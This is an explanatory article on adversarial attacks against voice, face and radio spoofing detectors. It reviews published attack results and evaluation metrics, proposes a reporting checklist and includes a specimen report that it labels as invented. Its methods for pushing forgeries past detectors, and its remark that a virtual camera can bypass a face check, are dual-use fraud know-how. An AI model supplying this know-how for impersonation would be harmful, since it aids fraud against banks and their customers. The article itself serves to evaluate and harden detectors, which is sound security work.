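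The attack was also short, at 20 iterations. Kayhan and Yan had needed 100 to attack an undefended RawGAT-ST, and Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate. The adaptive attack maximises only the final score, and the identity approximation gives it no direct information about how to reduce the score drop. A better attack might include the drop in its objective, which would target the defence's weak point directly. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more iterations or more random draws could produce higher error rates, so 25.0% is better read as a minimum.

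The test was small because the attack is slow. At the speeds reported for AASIST, light purification takes about 6 seconds and strong purification about 48. Attacking one recording takes 20 iterations of eight runs each, or 160 runs, which would last between 16 minutes and just over two hours if done one after another. That is a long time for researchers who must attack hundreds of recordings with several defences, but a fraudster may need only one recording and could run the attack for days.

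## Do face and radio spoofing detectors fail in the same way?

Face and radio detectors also fail under small gradient-based perturbations in digital tests. Outside those tests, they have some protection that a detector on a telephone line lacks, because a face normally reaches the network through a camera and a radio signal through the air. Passing through the camera or the air can ruin a perturbation that worked on a computer, unless the attacker designed it to survive.

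### Pixels, radio samples and their budgets

A face presentation attack detector decides whether a camera is looking at a live person or at a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Its input is usually a single colour image. According to *FA³-CLIP* (2025), researchers commonly treat the task as binary classification with a convolutional network, and some also train with depth maps, which help because a print is flat. A perturbation budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

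Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from small imperfections in its hardware. A receiver that accepts only known transmitters can use it to keep impostors out, although it doesn't detect forgeries as such. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) used 30 WiFi transmitters, 5 of them trusted, and trained networks to tell trusted from untrusted. The receiver's network takes 256 samples from the fixed opening of a transmission. Each sample has two components, which together record the wave's strength and phase, so the network has 512 input values.

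Satellite navigation spoofing detectors look for counterfeit signals that would make a receiver report a false position. *Generative AI for Secure Physical Layer Communications* (2024) describes one that works at the acquisition stage, when the receiver first finds each satellite. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) trains recurrent and transformer networks on simulated attacks to check signals as they arrive. An arXiv search found no test of such a detector under FGSM or PGD, though tests may exist elsewhere.

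Radio researchers usually state the budget as a perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels. At −20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. If it changes every value by the same ε, then ε is 10% of the signal's root-mean-square level. The same scale gives a rough comparison with the other domains. The earlier speech example with ε = 0.001 comes to −34 dB. A change of 8 to an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 128 is

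20 · log₁₀(8 / 128) ≈ −24 dB

The image figure is generous to the attacker's subtlety, because much of an image's power is just its average brightness.

The same power budget can also allow different amounts of energy under different norms. Yuan and Sahay use the same number, √P, to limit the total length of a perturbation under the Euclidean norm and the change to each value under the maximum norm. With 512 values, the maximum-norm perturbation has 512 times the energy, or 27 dB more. This doesn't affect their plots if they measured the ratio on the finished perturbations, as their definition of it implies.

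### Face detectors in digital tests

*AdvFAS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested face detectors against PGD attacks on two datasets. The spoofs in WMCA include prints, video replays and masks, while those in CASIA-SURF 3DMask are all masks. The researchers perturbed only the spoofed faces, as a fraudster would. Each cell gives accuracy on clean faces, then on perturbed spoofs.

| Detector, dataset | Ordinary training | PGD training, ε = 8/255 | AdvFAS |
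|---|---|---|---|
| Depthnet, WMCA | 91.1% / 22.2% | 22.3% / 100% | 87.3% / 92.0% |
| ResNet-18, WMCA | 87.6% / 5.6% | 27.4% / 90.2% | 90.3% / 98.0% |
| ResNet-50, WMCA | 89.9% / 20.3% | 21.0% / 99.9% | 88.6% / 97.8% |
| CMFL, WMCA | 86.6% / 2.1% | 79.3% / 100% | 86.1% / 95.9% |
| FAS-wrapper, WMCA | 92.3% / 2.4% | 73.8% / 99.0% | 87.6% / 94.2% |
| Patchnet, WMCA | 91.6% / 4.5% | 74.2% / 97.5% | 88.1% / 95.2% |
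| Depthnet, CASIA-SURF 3DMask | 99.6% / 31.3% | 68.5% / 100% | 99.8% / 99.9% |

Four of the seven accuracy results for the ordinary detectors under attack are below 6%, although Chen and colleagues summarise them as "around 20%". CMFL did worst even though it combines colour with depth, so a second sensor gave no protection here, presumably because the attack could alter both inputs. The drop is as severe as in the white-box tests on speech. The study gives perturbation budgets for the training attacks but not for the test attack, so it is unclear how small a perturbation would suffice.

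In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give their test budget as "8 pixels", which probably means 8/255. They used OULU-NPU, a collection of 4,950 videos of real faces, prints and replays filmed on six mobile devices. They tested CDCN, a convolutional detector trained on OULU-NPU, and SAFAS, a detector based on a ResNet-18 and trained on other collections. The table gives the share of spoofs that each detector accepted as real at a fixed threshold.

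| Detector | No perturbation | One PGD step | Ten PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | 11.2% | 14.5% | 40.8% |
| SAFAS | 15.1% | 93.1% | 100% |

Errors on real faces stayed between 6% and 7% because the attack didn't alter them. An arXiv search found no comparable white-box test from 2025 or 2026 on OULU-NPU.

Xu and colleagues credit CDCN's better resistance to its convolution, which takes differences between neighbouring pixels, but their other results make this doubtful. Simba, an attack that only queries the detector for scores, got 36.1% of spoofs past CDCN after one query and 62.3% after 1,000. Simba perturbations computed on SAFAS got 72.4% past it. (The table's source and target headings seem to be swapped, but the error rates on real faces show which detector is which.) The 62.3% and 72.4% results did not rely on CDCN's gradients, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, although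 ten PGD steps may also be too few. Simba may also have made larger changes, since the study states no comparable limit for it. Either way, 40.8% is a minimum for CDCN's worst case.

### A doubtful recovery

Adversarial training appears to restore the face detectors' accuracy on perturbed spoofs almost completely, but to greatly reduce their accuracy on clean faces. Doubling the training budget to 16/255 lowered FAS-wrapper's clean accuracy further, from 73.8% to 52.5%. The adversarially trained speech detectors lost far less clean accuracy.

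Some of these networks seem to have stopped detecting spoofs at all. CMFL's clean accuracy after PGD training is 79.27%, the same as that of a ResNet-18 trained with another form of adversarial training and a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns. Three different networks are unlikely to match to four digits unless each gave the same answer to nearly every clean face. If 79.27% of the clean test faces belong to one class, a network that always names that class scores 79.27%. Always naming the other class would score 20.73%, which is close to the 20.99% scored by the ResNet-50 in the table.

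All these networks still classified nearly every perturbed spoof correctly. One group of them must therefore have classified unperturbed spoofs as real and perturbed spoofs as spoofs, whichever class is larger. Those networks had learned to recognise the perturbation and would accept an ordinary printed photo as real. This could easily happen if only spoofs were perturbed in training, as in Chen and colleagues' own method, because a perturbation would then always indicate a spoof.

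The choice of threshold may explain part of the problem. On CASIA-SURF 3DMask, the adversarially trained networks had areas under the curve of 68% to 81%, so their scores still carried some information. But 100% accuracy on perturbed spoofs does not by itself show that a detector works.

AdvFAS tries to avoid the loss by adding a second output, called a corrector. The detector gives each face a score f between 0 and 1, where 1 means real, and the corrector gives a factor g, also between 0 and 1. The final score is f × g. If a perturbed mask gets f = 0.9 and g = 0.1, its final score is 0.09 and the system rejects it. Perturbed faces enter only the corrector's training loss, which limits their effect on the detector's own decisions. Because g can't exceed 1, the corrector can't raise the score of a real face that the detector has wrongly rejected, although the paper's theory assumes that it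 can.

This design kept clean accuracy within about five points of ordinary training, and its results don't look like those of a detector that gives every input the same answer. It is weaker against an attacker who targets both outputs. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests, the average of clean and attacked accuracy stayed at or above 70%. If clean accuracy was still near 90%, an average of 70% would mean the system caught only about half of the perturbed spoofs.

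### Radio fingerprinting under FGSM and PGD

Yuan and Sahay reverse the usual roles. The legitimate transmitter adds the perturbation to fool an eavesdropper's classifier, which detects whether a trusted device is sending. The transmitter computes the perturbation using the intended receiver's network, so this is a transfer attack on the eavesdropper's network.

The receiver's network was 88.4% accurate on clean signals recorded on a different day from its training data. The accuracy of an eavesdropper unaware of the attack fell to as little as 30% under FGSM and 20% under PGD. Accuracy under PGD began to decline at about −33 dB, a ratio close to that of the speech attacks. With two classes, 20% is far worse than guessing. Transfer between speech detectors was usually much weaker. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because both networks were small and fully connected, and in one of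 the two settings they had the same hidden layers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well attacks transfer between convolutional radio detectors.

Adversarial training helped only against weaker perturbations. The FGSM- and PGD-trained eavesdroppers started to become less robust at about −27 dB. Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained network then became more accurate again as the perturbation grew. Above −10 dB it outperformed the intended receiver, which filters out perturbations before classifying. Yuan and Sahay attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, which is plausible because the network fell steadily further behind their own method under PGD. The diagnosis is less certain than in the image studies, which attacked each network using that network's own gradients.

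The paper's own defense converts the signal into a spectrogram. The perturbations mostly affected very low or very high frequencies, while the network relied on the middle ones, and accuracy was up to 40 points higher than with adversarial training. When the transmitter knew about the spectrogram and attacked it directly, accuracy fell to a low level. The defense therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about it, as is also true of smoothing filters for speech.

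Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, tested a different threat to radio detectors. They trained a generator to forge signals that a neural detector accepts as authentic, rather than perturbing an existing forgery.

### Through a camera or a radio channel

Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, explain why a digital perturbation often fails against a face detector. The attacker has to show the perturbed image to the system's camera on a screen or on paper. Recapture by the camera distorts the perturbation and adds new traces of the screen or print, which the detector uses to identify spoofs. Their convolutional detector was 93.2% accurate on test images, and standard attacks stopped working after recapture.

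Attackers can plan for the distortions that printing and replay introduce. Zhang, Tondi and Barni optimised the perturbation over many simulated distortions, using the same averaging that defeats randomised defences, and report success against a system that used a real phone camera. In *AdvGen*, Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023) trained a generative network to anticipate printing and replay, and report success rates of up to 82%. Both attacks penalise large perturbations instead of setting a fixed limit as FGSM does, and Patnaik and colleagues note that physical attacks need much stronger perturbations than digital ones.

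Visible patterns can also remain effective when filmed. Chen and colleagues printed adversarial glasses, put them on masks and filmed the result. An ordinary Depthnet recognised only 20.4% of these images as spoofs, although the researchers had designed the glasses to fool CMFL.

The camera offers no protection if the attacker can bypass it. In remote verification, the customer's own device supplies the video, and Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can install a virtual camera that feeds in any image. A small perturbation then reaches the detector intact, but the attacker may not need one. When Xu and colleagues resubmitted genuine face images as an attack, each of the three detectors they tested accepted at least 93% of them. A perturbation is useful mainly when the attacker has no suitable genuine image, for example because the system asks for a new head movement.

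A radio channel weakens a signal and shifts its phase. Suppose an attacker computes the perturbation (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) for the earlier three-value detector and transmits it on top of someone else's signal. If the attacker's path shifts the phase by half a cycle, the receiver gets (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the score falls by 0.35 instead of rising by 0.35.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, found this problem with networks that identify a signal's modulation, the way it encodes data. Perturbations designed without regard to the channel failed, and those designed for one receiver's channel worked only on that receiver. To fool several receivers, the researchers had to optimise one perturbation for all of them together. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier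 over Wireless Channels* (2020) describes attacks that need only the channel's statistical distribution. Yuan and Sahay include a channel in their equations but appear to have added the perturbations to recorded signals, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the perturbations would survive transmission.

In the most realistic radio test, *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that authenticates Iridium communication satellites by their transmitters' fingerprints. They used gradient descent to find one jamming signal that works on many messages, and a channel emulator to reproduce signal fading and weakening. At −30 dB, a thousandth of the satellite's signal power, the jamming caused an error rate of 50%. Like FGSM, the attack assumes access to the model's weights. It makes the system reject genuine messages, but getting a forged message accepted is harder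 because the attacker's own transmitter leaves its fingerprint on everything it sends.

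## How should robustness be measured and reported?

The operator of a deployed detector chooses one threshold before the attacker calls. To compute the equal error rate (EER), the researcher chooses a different threshold after the attack, at which the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates match. A bank can't reset its threshold this way because it would need to know which calls were forgeries.

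In this invented example, five real recordings score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and five forgeries score between −6 and −2. The threshold is 0, so the detector makes no errors. Three attacks then change the scores:

| Attack | Real recordings | Forgeries | Forgeries accepted | Real recordings rejected | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% |
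| C | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | −6.5, −6, −5.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 40% |

The equal error rate (EER) does not show how a detector performs at the threshold in use. Under attack A, the detector accepts every forgery, but the EER stays at zero because a new threshold of 1.8 would separate the classes perfectly. Attacks B and C have the same EER because every score under C is 7 lower than under B, which leaves the ranking unchanged. At the threshold in use, however, the detector accepts every forgery under B and rejects every genuine customer under C.

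The RawGAT-ST results of Kayhan and Yan show the same problem in a real detector. PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.005 got 73.2% of the forgeries the detector had rejected past its fixed threshold, but the EER under this attack was only 21.0%. A reader who saw only the EER would think that about one forgery in five gets through.

The EER also exaggerates the difference between detectors. Under the same budget, AASIST's EER was 61.9%, about three times RawGAT-ST's, but its attack success rate was 94.0%, less than a third higher than RawGAT-ST's.

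The EER is still worth reporting because it measures how well the scores rank real speech above forgeries after the attack. The success rate is also incomplete because it leaves out forgeries that passed before the attack. If a detector accepts 10% of clean forgeries and the attack succeeds on half of the rest, 55% of all forgeries get through.

### Accepted forgeries or rejected customers

Schäfer and Ludwig (2025), in *When Voices Deceive*, used several measures because earlier studies had relied on EER, which doesn't show the direction of the errors. They tested LCNN, SpecRNet, RawNet3 and a detector combining the self-supervised encoder Wav2Vec2 with AASIST. White-box FGSM and Euclidean PGD attacks affected all four, and affected LCNN and SpecRNet most.

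Malafide, the learned filter described earlier, caused opposite errors in different detectors. It made LCNN and SpecRNet accept forgeries, while RawNet3 and the Wav2Vec2 detector still recognised forgeries but rejected many real recordings. Filtering a forgery would not help a fraudster against the last two, but the attack would raise the EER of all four detectors if the researchers filtered real speech too.

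False rejections can still be an attacker's goal. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) tested a commercial detector made by their employer, Resemble AI, using chains of everyday alterations such as reverberation, noise and compression. The 100 chains that shifted the score most all made real speech look fake. The best two-step chain, artificial reverberation followed by a speech codec, raised a real recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone could use this to discredit an authentic recording, a benefit that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". The search covered only four real and four fake recordings, too few to show how common the weakness is.

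Researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, at the same fixed threshold. If an attacker might want to cause either error, researchers should test attacks on each class separately.

### What ASVspoof 5 measures

The fifth ASVspoof challenge stopped using EER as its main metric for detectors. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, define a detection cost instead:

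cost = β × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The weight β reflects how common and how expensive each error is. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are forgeries and that accepting one costs ten times as much as rejecting a real recording:

β = (1 / 10) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 1.9

A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1. To apply this formula to RawGAT-ST, we assume that the attacker perturbs every forgery. On clean recordings, both error rates are about 1.3% at the operating threshold, which gives a cost of about 0.04. PGD raises the false acceptance rate to about 73% and the cost to about 0.76. The detector then prevents only about a quarter of the losses the bank would suffer without it.

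The challenge reports a minimum and an actual value of this cost. The minimum uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the evaluation data, which the organisers can find because they know the labels. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance at −ln(1.9), or about −0.64. This threshold is right if the scores are log-likelihood ratios, meaning the logarithm of the recording's probability if it is bona fide divided by its probability if it is spoofed.

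| Team | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open condition | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T24, closed condition | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |

T45 had the best detector in the open condition, where teams could use outside data and pretrained encoders, but it accepted every forgery at the fixed threshold of −0.64. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1, all of which are above that threshold. T24's EER was four times as high as T45's, but its scores worked at the fixed threshold.

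T45's detector could still be useful. The challenge encouraged calibrated scores but didn't require them, and a bank could have rescaled the scores or chosen another threshold. But an adversarial attack can cause the same kind of failure by moving scores across the threshold while largely preserving their order. The minimum cost and the EER would both miss much of that damage, so a robustness report needs the actual cost or the two error rates at a fixed threshold.

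ASVspoof 5 was the first edition of the challenge to include adversarial attacks. Seven of the 16 attacks in its evaluation set apply a learned filter to a forgery. Three use the Malafide filter to fool detectors, three use the Malacopula filter to fool the speaker verifier, and one uses both. None is an FGSM or PGD perturbation with a fixed ε.

The ASVspoof 5 organisers generated the forged recordings in advance, and every team scored the same files. The organisers trained their own stand-in detectors, including AASIST and an LCNN, and used them to build and tune the forgeries. No team's detector faced an attack computed on its own gradients, so the challenge tests something closer to a transfer attack. A low error rate therefore gives little assurance that a detector would withstand an attacker who has its weights.

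The 2024 results also combine all attacks into one figure per team. It would be more useful to compare forgeries with and without a filter, which the evaluation set allows for some attacks. For example, attack A18 is A17 with Malafide added, so the difference in error between them would measure the filter's effect. In a later journal paper on the challenge, *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that many systems perform well overall, but that performance degrades under adversarial attacks.

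Newer challenges don't necessarily include adversarial attacks. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests detectors on recordings altered by compression, noise, music and reverberation. It ranks teams by EER, for simplicity and consistency with earlier benchmarks.

### What a report should state

Most of the rules for reporting robustness come from research on images. Carlini and colleagues published the best-known checklist in 2019, but they describe its items as neither necessary nor sufficient. A completely ineffective defence can satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time failed to satisfy at least one.

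Answering a checklist can also become a formality. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers one item by item. For the threat model, meaning the attacker's goals and powers, it states that the defence has no denoiser and no detector of adversarial inputs, but gives no norm or budget. For adaptive attacks, it lists three, but two of them, Carlini-Wagner and a version of PGD, are general-purpose attacks.

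AutoAttack, which Mamede and colleagues used on face detectors, fixes the set of attacks and their settings, leaving researchers fewer choices to make. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare image classifiers at the same perturbation budgets. Researchers can't use the standard version unchanged on spoofing detectors, because one of its loss functions needs more than two classes. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps researchers define the threat model.

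For a spoofing detector, a report should state:

- the attacker's goal and which class of recordings the attack changed, because perturbing real speech as well can push the EER towards 100%
- what the attacker knows about the weights, front end, threshold and any defence, because white-box EERs in Kawa and colleagues' tests were up to 14 times the transfer EERs
- the norm, ε, the unit and the point where the perturbation enters, because ε = 5 on a log spectrum can mean a threefold or a 100,000-fold change in power
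- the signal-to-noise ratio or the result of a listening test, because neither norm measures what people hear
- the loss, step size, number of iterations and restarts, so that others can repeat the attack and judge whether it stopped too early
- the threshold and the recordings used to set it
- the training, development and test data, and whether they share forgery methods
- the number of recordings attacked, with a confidence interval
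- both error rates on clean recordings, because a detector can recognise perturbed forgeries and still miss ordinary ones, as some face detectors seem to have done
- results at several values of ε, because one value doesn't show where the detector starts to fail
- results under an attack stronger than FGSM, because RawNet3's EER was 21% under FGSM and up to 85% under FAB
- for any defence, the result of an adaptive attack
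- where to find the code, or at least the score of each recording before and after the attack.

Researchers should set the threshold using development recordings. If they set it at the EER point of the test set, they use labels that an operator would not have. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) similarly requires teams to score each test recording independently and bars them from using the evaluation data to normalise their scores. Researchers must also use the same threshold before and after the attack.

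The choice of data can matter as much as the attack. AASIST had an EER of about 1% on ASVspoof 2019, but when Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on ASVspoof 5 data, its EER was 29.1%. ASVspoof 5 has more varied recordings, stronger forgeries and compressed audio, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, a robustness result on one database can't be assumed to hold on another.

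For n attacked recordings and a success rate p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 600 forgeries, a success rate of 73.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 77%. With 120 forgeries, the interval would be about 65% to 81%. The formula for these intervals fails when the attack never succeeds, because it gives a width of zero. The upper limit is then about 3/n, where n is the number of forgeries, so an attack that fails on all 120 forgeries is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%. These intervals treat the recordings as independent and cover only sampling error. Recordings from the same speaker or synthesis method may give similar results, and a retrained network may behave differently, so a study should also report several training runs where it can.

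An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested, which takes more than running PGD through it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and source code to find possible weaknesses. They then usually wrote a loss suited to gradient descent, chose a method for minimising it, and revised both after each attempt. A report should describe the failed attempts as well as the final attack, so that readers can judge how hard the researchers tried to break the defence.

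Published code makes it much faster to evaluate a defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the image defences they studied as evaluating their security. A company that cannot release its detector could still publish the detector's test scores, so that readers could calculate error rates at any threshold.

### What a guarantee would add

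When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a defined set of perturbations by proving that none of them changes the label. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain a certificate for a neural network.

The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a recording and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per sample, and a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that label. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

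R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For a linear detector, noise shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If the recording lies a distance R from the boundary, the share of noisy copies that stay on the same side is Φ(R/σ), and solving for R gives the formula. This distance is exact for a linear detector, while for any other detector the boundary of the smoothed version is at least R away.

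The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including ones that no attack has found. But R is small for audio. Take σ = 0.005, a tenth of the level of the earlier speech example, and suppose that 99% of noisy copies receive the same label. Then

R = 0.005 × 2.33 ≈ 0.012

The smallest FGSM perturbations used by Kawa and colleagues have a Euclidean length of about 0.126, which is 11 times the certified radius. To certify robustness to perturbations of this size with the same 99% agreement, σ would have to be 0.054. The noise would then be slightly louder than the speech, and the detector would have to find faint traces of synthesis through it.

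A certificate can also apply to a wrong label, because the majority label is not always correct. Researchers estimate p from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong. A Euclidean radius also gives little assurance against filters such as Malafide, which can change the waveform by far more than that radius.

Kayhan and Yan included randomised smoothing among the defences they compared, averaging the detector's score over 100 noisy copies of the input in the adaptive test. Smoothing raised AASIST's clean EER from 1.2% to 14.4%, and the EER under adaptive PGD was 32.5%. They report no certified radii, so these are empirical attack results and don't guarantee robustness.

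### A bound on random errors

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents PV-VASM, a method that bounds the probability that a randomly chosen alteration makes the detector mislabel a recording. The alteration might be background noise at a random level between 15 and 30 dB below the speech.

The method draws many alterations and records Z, the probability that the detector gives to the correct label each time. The detector makes an error when Z falls below one half. For any negative number t, the Chernoff inequality states that

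P(Z < ½) ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) × e^(−t/2)

PV-VASM estimates the right-hand side from k batches of n alterations each, takes the largest of the k estimates and divides it by a safety factor δ, usually 0.9. It also searches for the value of t that gives the lowest bound.

The bound can be far above the true error rate. Suppose Z is 0.9 for 99% of alterations and 0.1 for the other 1%. The true error rate is 1%, but the lowest bound the inequality allows is 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 20%. A poor PV-VASM result can therefore mean either that the detector is fragile or that the bound is loose, as Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge.

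Because the method relies on random samples, the estimate itself can be too low. The probability of this is at most

( 1 + n(1 − δ)² / c² )^(−k)

where c measures how much e^(tZ) varies relative to its average. With n = 1,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.9, the limit is negligible for c = 1, but about 0.1% for c = 5. Kushnir and colleagues wanted a limit of one in a million, so they would reject the second result. They also have to estimate c from the same samples, with an approximation that they say needs replacing when c is large.

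They applied the method to a detector that combines Wav2Vec2 with AASIST, using 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5 that the detector had classified correctly. The table gives the share of recordings for which they could certify an error probability below 1%.

| Random alteration | Certified recordings |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Volume change, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Pitch shift, up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% |
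| Background noise, 15–30 dB below the speech | 38.7% |
| Room reverberation | 8.7% |

PV-VASM can also bound the error rate on speech from a particular synthesis system, which randomised smoothing can't do. For speech from the commercial service ElevenLabs, the bound fell from 33% to 20% after the detector trained on samples from that service.

None of these bounds applies to an attacker who chooses the worst alteration. Suppose a forgery scores 0.3 below the threshold on the earlier linear detector with 64,000 weights. A perturbation with random signs has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of getting it past the threshold, while a gradient-sign perturbation of the same size succeeds every time.

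The symbol ε can cause confusion. In PV-VASM it is the highest error probability the researcher will tolerate, while in FGSM and PGD it is the largest permitted change to the input.

### An invented specimen report

The following report describes a test that never took place. All its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | LCNN on LFCC features, ordinary training, no added defence |
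| Attacker's goal | Get a spoofed recording accepted; real speech left unchanged |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, front end and threshold |
| Budget | Maximum norm, ε up to 0.0005, added to a waveform between −1 and 1 |
| Audibility at ε = 0.0005 | Median speech-to-perturbation ratio 38 dB; 20 listeners matched recordings to originals in 52% of 600 answers |
| Attack | PGD on the cross-entropy loss for the label "bona fide"; step size ε/10, 200 iterations, 10 random restarts |
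| Convergence check | 400 iterations raised the success rate by 0.4 points at ε = 0.0001 |
| Threshold | Set for 2% false rejections on the ASVspoof 2019 development set, then fixed |
| Test data | ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set; 1,000 forgeries that the detector rejects and 1,000 real recordings, drawn at random |
| Clean result, full evaluation set | 2.4% false rejections, 9.1% false acceptances, EER 4.8% |
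| Attack without gradients | 17% success at ε = 0.0001 |
| Very large budget | 100% success at ε = 1 |
| Repeat training | Three networks; 39% to 45% success at ε = 0.0001 |
| Published material | Code, weights, list of test files, scores before and after attack |

The success rates at the fixed threshold are:

| ε | FGSM | PGD | 95% interval for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 9% | 12% | 10–14% |
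| 0.0001 | 28% | 41% | 38–44% |
| 0.00025 | 49% | 83% | 81–85% |
| 0.0005 | 55% | 98% | 97–99% |

The detector begins to fail well below the budget used in the listening test. The results show none of the warning signs of gradient masking, and doubling the iterations makes little difference, so the attack has probably converged.

### Two published studies against the list

Kayhan and Yan test purification in a white-box setting. Proteus uses neither gradients nor a norm, so only part of the list applies to it, but it is a useful example of how a company tests its own product.

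| Item | Kayhan and Yan | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Forgery accepted | Either error |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full, with and without knowledge of the defence | Scores from queries |
| Size of the change | 0.005 (maximum norm) or 1.0 (Euclidean); not given for Carlini-Wagner | Limits on transcription errors and speaker similarity |
| Signal-to-noise ratio or listening test | Missing | Missing |
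| Attack settings | Loss and iterations given; PGD step size and restarts missing | Search method given; settings of the alterations withheld |
| Threshold | EER point; source recordings not stated | Not stated |
| Test recordings | 600 forgeries and 600 real; 120 of each for the adaptive attack | 4 forgeries and 4 real |
| Confidence interval | Missing | Missing |
| Clean result | EER | Missing |
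| Several budgets | Missing | Not applicable |
| Adaptive attack | Yes, on two detectors | No result after retraining |
| Code | Released | No release mentioned |

Kayhan and Yan do well on some of the more demanding items. They chose the purifier's settings on development data, attacked the defence with knowledge of how it works, and released their code, which may include the attack settings missing from the paper. The lack of a listening test is a more serious omission. A Euclidean budget of 1.0 spread over four seconds gives the perturbation a level of about 0.004. This is only 22 dB below speech at a level of 0.05, so some listeners might hear it.

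The paper's most important omission is the attack success rate for defended detectors. It gives success rates only for undefended detectors and reports EER for defended ones. RawGAT-ST with selective purification had an EER of 13.3% under adaptive attack, but this doesn't show how many forgeries would pass the fixed threshold. Without the defence, the detector had an EER of 21.0% under ordinary PGD, while nearly three quarters of forgeries passed. The researchers could calculate the missing success rates from the scores they already have.

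Müller and colleagues control audio quality more carefully than limiting the perturbation's norm would. They discarded any chain of alterations that raised the transcription error rate to 15% or more or lowered speaker similarity to 0.80 or below, which removed 72% of the 17,405 candidates. But neither limit measures whether a listener would notice the change, and heavy reverberation can pass both.

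Resemble AI's results are hard to interpret without a threshold. The company says that a shift of 0.96 "nearly" flips the verdict on a real recording, although on a scale from 0 to 1 a shift that large should cross most thresholds. It also searched thousands of chains on eight recordings but reports no test of the best chains on new recordings, so some may work only on the recordings where the search found them. It retrains its detector on these chains and then repeats the search, but reports no error rates from before or after retraining.
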